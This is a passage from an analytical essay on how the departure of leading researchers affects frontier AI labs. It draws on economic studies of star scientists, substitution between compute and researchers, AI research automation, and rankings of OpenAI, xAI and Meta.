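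After a star's death, outsiders also published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. They worked on central questions in the subfield but drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars.

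This shows that the loss of a leading figure can make room for better ideas, which supports Kan and colleagues' point that a new team at Google might benefit from a blank slate. But the gain went to the subfield as a whole, not to the star's own institution. In AI, the people with the better ideas might be at a rival lab. To benefit, a lab that loses its leader has to hire such people or give its own lesser-known researchers the computing power that the leader's projects used.

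The choice of successor may matter too. The same study has suggestive evidence that fewer newcomers entered a subfield when the star's key collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. A lab that promotes the departed leader's closest deputy might therefore lose the leader's ideas without making much room for new ones. But the deputy already knows the team and how it works. An outsider would bring fresh ideas but would have to build that knowledge, which Jaravel's results suggest takes years.

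### People compared with buildings

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the Allied bombing of the Second World War affected German and Austrian science. Losing 10% of human capital (scientists) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Dismissals of star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals.

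So losing people reduced output four times as much as losing the same share of buildings, and the effect lasted longer. The ratio may be different for researchers and chips, because an AI lab needs far more equipment than scientists did in the 1930s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment also suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output.

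German universities also couldn't hire replacements from among the scientists the government had excluded. A rich AI lab can recruit from anywhere and offer its remaining researchers more money or computing power to stay. It may therefore suffer less lasting damage than the German universities did.

### From papers and patents to months of progress

If a lab's progress slows by the same percentage as research output fell in these studies, the lab falls further behind schedule by that percentage of a month every month. The table shows three cases, assuming that the full slowdown starts on the day of the departure.

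| Slowdown | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the researchers lose 15% of their output | 5 days | 11 days |
| The whole lab loses 8% | 1 month | 2 months |
| The whole lab loses 15% | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |

The top row fits the finding that an inventor's death harms close collaborators but not the rest of the firm. If that holds for AI, a lab with thousands of researchers would lose little when one team left. The other two rows apply to a leader whose ideas guide everyone's work. All three estimates may be too high, because a growing supply of chips would make up for some of the lost research.

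The slowdown might also develop gradually. If a 15% loss built up evenly over eight years, roughly as it did among the inventors, the lab would be only two weeks behind after two years, compared with 3.6 months if the full loss began immediately. But AI labs may feel a loss sooner. Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline was gradual mainly in technologies where new patents build on old ones slowly. In faster-moving technologies, the loss appeared much sooner and lasted just as long. Frontier labs now set new records every few weeks, so they are probably closer to the faster pattern, though the loss could still take a year or two to develop.

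In either case, the delay is small compared with the eleven weeks that a developer typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. A lab that slowed by 8% would take more than two and a half years to fall that far behind its old path. So if a lab drops in the rankings within a few months of losing its chief scientist, the timing of releases is a more likely cause than an average-sized loss of research output. Over five years, an 8% slowdown would put the lab nearly five months behind, which is more than the gap between Google and Anthropic in September 2026.

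Even a small slowdown also makes it harder for a lab that is already behind to catch up. If Anthropic were a year from AGI, and Google were behind but moving at the same speed, Google would have to speed up by about 38% to get there first. If departures had slowed Google by 8%, it would have to speed up by about 50%.

### Rivals, hiring and very large decisions

When a researcher joins a rival, the rival may speed up as well. If one lab slowed by 8% and the other sped up by 8%, the gap between them would grow by nearly two months in a year, about twice as much as from the slowdown alone. The rival's gain might well be smaller at first, because a researcher who moves alone brings ideas and general skill but has to learn to work with a new team. There is less to learn if colleagues come too. Knowledge of the old lab's failures may also help the rival immediately, though patents and papers wouldn't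 show this benefit.

A lab that loses one star can recruit another, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Newcomers made up for the missing papers in a star's subfield within five years, but the star's coauthors never recovered. Like a subfield, a lab can bring in new people, but it has to pay them and persuade them to come. If its rivals are hiring from the same small group, the labs fill their vacancies by taking people from each other.

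The way AI labs organise their work is a bigger obstacle to applying these results. Medical researchers mostly work in small groups that choose their own problems, so if one group makes a bad choice, the others carry on. A frontier lab puts a large part of its computing power into a few training runs, and a bad decision about one of them affects everybody. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay and colleagues noted that collaboration may work differently where progress relies more heavily on capital equipment. In their 2019 paper, they advised against applying the results to fields with a different structure, such as high-energy physics, with its enormous teams.

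An average fall in papers or patents is also a poor measure of the effect of rare, very large decisions. According to FutureSearch, a disappointing base model can delay a lab by much of a year. A 15% slowdown would take five years to cause a nine-month delay. A leader's departure could therefore hurt a lab more than these averages suggest if the leader would have prevented such a mistake, and less if the leader would have made it.

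## Can computing power and AI systems replace lost researchers?

A lab that loses its leaders usually keeps its chips and may be able to buy more. It can also hand some of the departed leaders' work to AI systems. Either remedy works only if one input to research can make up for a shortage of another.

### More chips and fewer people

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that assumes a constant elasticity of substitution. If computing power K and researchers L count equally, research output R is

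R = (½ × K^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, a lab with enough chips can manage with few researchers. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose K, L and R all start at 1, then half the researchers leave and the lab quadruples its computing power. If σ is 2, then r is ½ and output rises to (½ × 2 + ½ × 0.71)², or 1.83 times the old level. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and output falls to 1/(½ × ¼ + ½ × 2), or 0.89 times the old level. In this second case, adding computing power shrinks only the first term in the denominator. The second term is already 1, so output can't rise above its old level however much computing power the lab adds.

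The elasticity matters much less when the loss is small. The table shows how much extra computing power would restore the old output:

| Researchers lost | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| 25% | 29% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% | no amount is enough |

The studies of bereaved scientists and inventors mostly found losses of 8% to 15%, which is close to the top row. A rich lab could make up for a loss of that size at any of these elasticities, but it would need more chips than it already planned to buy, because its rivals are buying more too. A leader whose judgement guided everyone else's work would be harder to replace. Losing that person could leave a staff of thousands no more productive than a much smaller one, which would put the lab in the lower rows, where the elasticity matters a great deal.

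### What the labs' own choices suggest

When salaries rise relative to the price of computing power, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing power per researcher. The strength of this response shows the elasticity of substitution between the two. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. By this measure, computing power replaces researchers easily.

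They then assumed that a lab may have to run an experiment nearly as large as the largest models to find out whether an idea works on them. Such experiments need more compute every year. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra experiments are worthless without extra researchers, so a lab that lost half its researchers could not make up any of the loss by running more experiments.

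The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries, and their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that every lab, in every year, used one third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity would not change. It would change if the true ratio shifted over time, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

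The right elasticity probably depends on the idea. Many small improvements have about the same value at every scale, so a lab can learn what it needs from small experiments, and the higher elasticity is more plausible. The lower figure is more plausible for ideas like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

The second version also suggests what a good research leader contributes. Whitfill and Wu multiply the number of experiments by a factor x, which represents how well researchers can predict large results from small ones. If a run one thousandth the size of a frontier model gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. They treat x as fixed, but a leader who is good at guessing which small results will hold up at scale in effect raises it. On this view, computing power can replace this kind of research judgement, but if x fell by half after such a leader left, the lab would need twice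 the research compute to learn as much.

### How much of a model's score comes from computing power

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Its share rose from 77% for the leading model of the first period to 88% for GPT-4.5, the leader in early 2025, while the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

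Skill mattered more below the frontier. With compute and release date accounted for, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Over the period, the major developers cut the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score by a factor of 50.

This is good evidence that a lab needs enormous computing power to lead, but it doesn't show that a lab with that power can do without its leaders. The 5,000-fold growth was between the best models at the start and end of the study. Labs competing at the same time are much closer in computing power, so differences in efficiency can decide their ranking. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between a developer's good models (at the 90th percentile) and its poor ones (at the 10th). By their coefficients, doubling the training compute of a model that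 scores 70% would raise its score to about 75%, while a 41-fold gain in efficiency would raise it to 89%. Some of the 41-fold range comes from models built for special purposes, but the range is wide enough for good and bad decisions to make a large difference.

The study also ends before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, and it calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of data, which leaves out the compute used for experiments. Someone also has to decide to spend money on compute. OpenAI's advantage in 2020 came largely from people who were willing to risk investing in scaling before it was proven to work, and a regression that attributes the result to compute can't identify who made that decision.

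Chips are at least easy to move to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra, and in the following week the computing power they used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. A lab whose chief scientist leaves in the middle of a project does not have to leave its chips idle, although nobody has shown that the replacement work at OpenAI was as valuable.

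### AI agents on the research staff

In the same publication, dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

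The agents also often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks with checkable outcomes.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text the agents produced. This is only weak evidence that agents do little planning, since an important decision may take only a sentence. However, OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue,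 and decide whether to scale a system up. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, eleven days later. Its scale, also from Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It either led or worked closely with people on more than 90%. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing.

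The rise is steep even if the exact figures are doubtful. Anthropic compiled them from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and according to its post on the index, its own models made the ratings. The figures also measure share of work rather than speed. If the remaining 74% takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up much less than one might expect from the 26%.

Labs' reports on their own productivity deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to assess automated research. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially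 before automating it fully. METR later inspected Anthropic and found such a speed-up, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the pace had doubled.

### Two research questions that agents could not answer

A better test of research ability is to give an agent a real question and let experts judge the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

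They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. With almost no help, they searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

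The two agents failed at judging what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests too small to support that decision, and never fundamentally changed course. Each finished with more than half its budget for model use unspent. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

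Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and found nearly all the same failures, but they have not yet published results for stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 or Astra. The finding may go out of date quickly. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a lab could use their verdicts as a reward in training. This test can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

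### Which part of the work a departed leader did

AI has taken over engineering much faster than the rest of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A lab that loses capable engineers can therefore use agents to do much of their work. That would make FutureSearch's worry about hundreds of mid-career staff less serious, although some of what those people know about a lab's own systems isn't written down where an agent could read it.

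Agents can set up and monitor experiments, but humans still usually decide whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too small. Senior researchers make many of these decisions, and the failures in the NeurIPS test suggest that losing those researchers would hurt a lab.

Chief scientists and model leads matter most for choosing a direction. In Kirgis's test, people chose the question, so the agents did not attempt this part. Models show some signs of improving at it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But an ordinary researcher is a lower standard than a celebrated chief scientist, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a project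 that will occupy most of a company's chips for months. Leaders also recruit other leaders, and none of these studies tested whether an AI system could do that.

Losing the people who choose the direction delays a project proportionally more when AI has automated the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 for choosing the approach and judging the results. If losing a leader doubles those 10 days, the project takes 110 days, or 10% longer. Now suppose AI does the other 90 days' work in nine. The project takes 19 days with the leader and 29 without, which is 53% longer. Both are far quicker than before, but rivals have similar tools, so losing the leader now puts the lab proportionally further behind them.

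A lab with weak judgement could also let its agents try ten directions and keep the best result, if it had enough chips and could tell which result was best. This would replace judgement with computing power, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. It works better for questions that small experiments can answer than for those that need an enormous training run, because few labs could afford ten of those runs.

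*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents an economic model in which AI can improve in two ways. It can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more of the tasks it already handles, or more capable, which reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so progress in one can't fully make up for neglect of another. Under that assumption, a lab that has lost the people who did the human-only tasks gains only a limited amount from running more agents until an AI system can take over those tasks. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, which could slow progress further.

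Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, guesses that only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If a lab could run thousands of copies of an AI model as good as those researchers, losing three or four people would hardly affect its research. This is the strong form of the optimistic argument, but on the evidence up to autumn 2026, no lab had such a model.

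### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Even if AI can't replace research leaders, it might speed up the rest of research so much that each model leads to the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, estimates how strong this effect would have to be to keep research accelerating without more staff or chips. The calculation goes as follows:

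1. Raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year, so the calculation assumes that 15% more research effort eventually yields algorithms about 15% more efficient.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that is one point better raises the lab's research effort by at least 15%.

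Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model released with Anthropic's first coding agent. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. Over 16 points, that is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and his coauthors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, it would be only 4% per point.

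Another method in the same paper suggests that the threshold is a long way off. It estimates the effect of a better model by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a factor γ of between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before the loop sustained itself, and if γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Labs do not publish this share, but it may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

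These estimates are rough, and each is an average that could hide a recent rise. They are consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up, because AI can make research permanently faster without making it keep accelerating. Cunningham and his coauthors expect the effect to strengthen, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also list several things that could stop an acceleration after it started, including shortages of chips and data, and local opposition to data centres, which had led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

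AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. However good the AI becomes, it can at most double overall efficiency, because the other half of the computation remains. Research would speed up for a while and then stall until somebody improved the other process. A lab that had lost the people who could improve it would stall for longer.

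Naam found slow progress on real tasks at OpenAI between June and October. This counts against a strong feedback loop, which should have shown up there. But OpenAI had restricted its most capable models for safety reasons during part of that period.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study by Forethought, also finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. But it describes faster-than-exponential growth that does not head toward infinity. Such growth could still turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability.

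### Whom automation favours

The lab with the best model has the best research assistant, and it can keep that model from rivals. Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5 is designed to give worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. A rival therefore can't fully replace lost researchers by renting Anthropic's public model. It needs a strong model of its own, so OpenAI, with Astra, is much better placed to absorb the loss of its staff than a lab that has fallen far behind.

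A lab with a weaker model could make up for it by running more copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures AI labour as N = K × C^γ, where K is the computing power that runs the agents and C grows exponentially with the model's score on Epoch's index. Google's best public model was 5.4 points behind Anthropic's in September 2026. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, Google would need 2.2 to 5.1 times as much computing power running agents as Anthropic to get the same AI labour. OpenAI, 0.8 points behind, would need only 13% to 27% more. The values of γ come from a combination of older studies, and the labs' unreleased models may be closer together or further apart than their public ones. The formula also assumes that many copies of a weaker model can do whatever a stronger one can, which may not be true of tasks the weaker model can't do at all.

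So automation gives the leader an advantage, but a rival with far more chips could cancel it as long as the feedback stays weak. In the earlier growth equation, feedback below the threshold means that b is less than zero. With b at −0.5, a lab one doubling behind needs a 29% advantage in its other inputs to win when the leader is two doublings from the goal. Under plain exponential growth, it would need 50%. If the feedback rises above the threshold, the leader's advantage grows with every model. Cunningham and his coauthors warn that even small differences in technical skill between firms could then create large gaps in power.

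Automation may also help the people who leave. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder, humans still direct the research, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. If a lab no longer needs thousands of engineers, a departing team that includes the right leaders can take most of the essential human skill with it. Safe Superintelligence has only a little over 50 employees. A departing team would still lack computing power, which it might have to buy from the company it had just left.

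## What happened at labs that lost their leaders?

The studies of scientists and inventors suggest that losing a leader reduces a lab's research output by perhaps 8% to 15%, which could take years to show in the rankings. The effect might be larger at some AI labs, which have lost many leaders at once. Over five months in 2024, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and its chief research officer. By March 2026, xAI had reportedly lost all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders.

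A fair comparison uses the lab's rank on the date of its main leadership loss and 6, 12 and 24 months later, where data exist. The index scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 allow this for public models, provided they aren't mixed with scores from other editions of the index. At the usual pace of frontier progress, one point on the index equals about 26 days.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has lost its research leaders twice. In December 2020 Dario Amodei and six colleagues left to start Anthropic, according to Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*. Amodei had been vice-president of research, and the group included Jared Kaplan, best known for his work on scaling laws. This edition of Epoch's index starts in 2023, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's rank before the departures. But 27 months after them, OpenAI released GPT-4, which led the index for nearly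 a year. In the summer of 2023 Anthropic's best model was five points behind. Anthropic overtook OpenAI 38 months after the departures, by 0.3 points.

The second wave of departures from OpenAI included more senior people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in mid-May 2024, and his close colleague Jan Leike followed within hours, according to Hetzner's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024). John Schulman left in August, and Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the company's 11 founders remained. On 25 September, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving, along with Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research. Hetzner's *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (2024) described Altman as scrambling for an explanation. The Decoder asked why anyone would leave a company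 that might be on the verge of AGI, and whether OpenAI was bluffing.

When Sutskever left, OpenAI was in first place, 1.6 points ahead of Google. It was also first six months, one year, and two years after he left, with leads of 2.4, 2.4, and 5.8 points. The last figure overstates OpenAI's lead because it compares a "Pro" model with Anthropic's best public model while Anthropic was holding back a stronger one. With the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the lead was 2.7 points.

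OpenAI set ten records on the index between Sutskever's departure and June 2026, when Anthropic took first place, and led for 632 of those 755 days. Its best score rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out the day before Sutskever left, and then by about 17 points a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Pro.

### How much of this OpenAI inherited

Leaders can leave behind enough unfinished work to keep a lab going for a while, and OpenAI's leaders left a great deal. If its Q* project led to o1, OpenAI had its most important idea of the period at least six months before Sutskever left. It released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, thirteen days before Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their departures. Those who stayed also inherited the base model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI reportedly kept using up to the first GPT-5 models.

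So the records up to the autumn of 2025 mainly show that OpenAI could develop what it already had. That still took some judgement, because after much of the old leadership had left, somebody had to see that training models to reason was a better use of the chips than training a larger model without reasoning. OpenAI also trained one of those, GPT-4.5, which beat the last version of GPT-4o by 8 points but scored 5 points lower than o1.

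OpenAI's top score rose by 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, and by 21 points a year from there to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If the lab had depended on work its former leaders left behind, its progress should have slowed as that work aged. Anthropic sped up at about the same time, so the cause of the speedup may have been something common to both labs, such as better coding agents, but OpenAI still had people who could make use of it.

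Most of the people who replaced OpenAI's departed leaders already worked there. Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, replaced Sutskever, and Mark Chen, who had long been expected to succeed McGrew, took over research from him. Azoulay's work on star scientists gave some reason to worry about promoting a departed leader's deputies, but OpenAI promoted them and stayed ahead, perhaps because they already knew which unfinished projects were worth funding.

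Returning staff explain less, because OpenAI had already set seven of the ten records when Zoph came back in January 2026 with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, noted that the three would report, directly or through Zoph, to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and not to Chen. Noam Shazeer arrived from Google in June, less than three months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, probably too late to have shaped its pre-training.

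OpenAI also had plenty of chips and money, a popular product that brought in more of both, and a head start on reasoning models. A lab with the same departures and none of these advantages might have done much worse.

### Grading Gwern's forecast

Since hearing in 2021 about the people leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, Gwern had wondered whether OpenAI was losing its judgement. In 2024 he said a decaying OpenAI would slow down, look glossier and report ever bigger financial numbers while it gradually lost its lead, until the product cycle could no longer explain the delay.

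The lab reported the bigger financial numbers that were expected, but a healthy lab would too. The expected slowdown did not happen, at least by Epoch AI's measure. Anthropic, one of the places where Gwern had expected the visionaries to go, took the lead in June 2026. Its margin was less than a point, though, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September with a record score of 167, according to Epoch AI's later page on the model.

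As a fairly sharp test, Gwern also asked whether OpenAI had enough ideas in prototype for a GPT-6. He presumed that the lab had settled GPT-5 before November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman. OpenAI can call any model GPT-6, so the name alone proves little. But the lab had a record-setting model 28 months after Sutskever left, and Gwern doubted it could produce that kind of model, so this result counts against him.

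His point about safety staff is harder to judge. By August 2024, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of AGI were still at OpenAI, a former member of the group told Fortune (2024). There is little sign that these departures left OpenAI short of useful ideas. But the safety incidents of 2026 led it to pause training and shelve a release. More safety researchers might have prevented some of this, in which case the departures delayed OpenAI, but nobody has shown that the departures and the incidents are connected.

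After a little over two years, the forecast has on balance been wrong about OpenAI. Gwern allowed for a long run of success before the missed idea, so he could still be right, but each new record makes that less likely.

### xAI

All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI reportedly left over about two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, dates the first exit to 2024 and reports that about a dozen senior engineers had also left. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving, and Jimmy Ba, co-author of a famous method for training neural networks, resigned within 24 hours. The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training, and Ross Nordeen, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s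 AI company* (2026).

xAI's data centre, Colossus, had more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, could supply more capital. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but it labels both figures speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used seven to eight times as much computing power. Grok 4 still scored three points lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later.

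Grok 4 was nevertheless xAI's high point. In July 2025 it was 0.6 points, or about two weeks, behind the record. By the day Wu announced his departure, xAI had released nothing better and was in fifth place, 9.3 points behind. So most of xAI's decline came before the final wave of departures began.

The founders may have left xAI because it was doing badly, or Musk may have wanted new people for the same reason. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He described the exits as part of a planned reorganisation, and said that some employees suit a company's early stage better than its later ones. This uncertainty about why leaders leave is what led economists to study sudden deaths.

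Grok 4.20 came out a week after Wu's announcement and scored 152.1, so the departing founders must have done much of the work on it. The next release, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored nearly three points lower. Grok 4.5 beat Grok 4.20 by 1.8 points in July, and Grok 4.6 scored another 2.3 points higher in August. Taken alone, the spring and summer results look like an interruption followed by a recovery.

A longer view makes the effect of the final wave look very small:

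| Period | xAI's gain in points a year |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 (December 2024) to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 28 |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 (February 2026) | 8.5 |
| Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 8.4 |

xAI's pace hardly changed when the last founders left. It had already dropped sharply in the summer of 2025, when xAI had nearly caught up and there was less left to copy. Earlier departures may have contributed to that drop, but so might the difficulty of getting past the leaders.

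Macrohard, xAI's project to build an agent that could do any office worker's job, reportedly paused when its leader, Toby Pohlen, left weeks after taking it over. For replacements, xAI hired two people from the coding company Cursor, and Musk went back through applicants xAI had turned down, which suggests the lab couldn't hire whomever it liked.

Whether xAI has since caught up depends on the index. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was essentially level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. On Epoch's index, Grok 4.6 was 4.9 points, or about four months, behind the same model, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. xAI wasn't first on either index.

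Musk promised that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". It fell short of that on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a narrow test of tax work, where it passed 5% of attempts and the best model passed 10.8%. GPT-6 Astra passed slightly fewer than Grok, so the test is weak evidence of how the models compare overall.

### Meta

Meta replaced its leaders because it was falling behind. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 was one point behind the record. The best version of Llama 4, released in April 2025, was 11.6 points behind, or nearly ten months. After Llama 4's poor reception, Mark Zuckerberg set up a new lab under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and began hiring at unprecedented pay.

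Kahn and Goldman describe pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions. The Next Web reports up to $300 million over four years. Meta hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and later Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Murati's company. Wired reported in August 2025 that two recruits had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Yann LeCun, Meta's most famous scientist and a sceptic of language models, left Meta later that year.

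Six months was too soon to judge Meta's hiring campaign. At the start of July 2025, Meta was eighth on Epoch's index, 14.5 points behind the record. Six months later it had released nothing better and had fallen to tenth, 22 points behind. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model scored 152.6, six points behind the record. By July, a year after the campaign, Meta was fifth, but the gap had grown to nearly ten points because OpenAI and Anthropic had also improved.

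Meta released later versions quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted Meta among six labs with a model above 50 on its index in July, up from two labs in early June. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier. The strongest version, then in limited preview, was behind only two Anthropic models. The generally available version tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, a day before OpenAI released Astra.

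Meta's money brought it back into contention after about nine months, but it is less clear that Meta needed to spend it on famous researchers. A good part of the improvement came from adding reasoning, which everyone else had already done and Llama 4 lacked. DeepSeek's V3, which also lacked reasoning, had almost exactly the same score as Llama 4, and DeepSeek gained 6.6 points within a month by releasing R1, a reasoning model. The same change might account for a third of the 19.5 points that Meta gained between Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

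Other labs also caught up as much without paying such salaries. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored two points more than the best model Meta had released by the end of August. Meta's recruits may have sped up its progress, since it started so late. But a lab can get within six months of the frontier in several ways, and paying extra for stars would be easiest to justify if Meta went on to take first place.

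### Thinking Machines Lab

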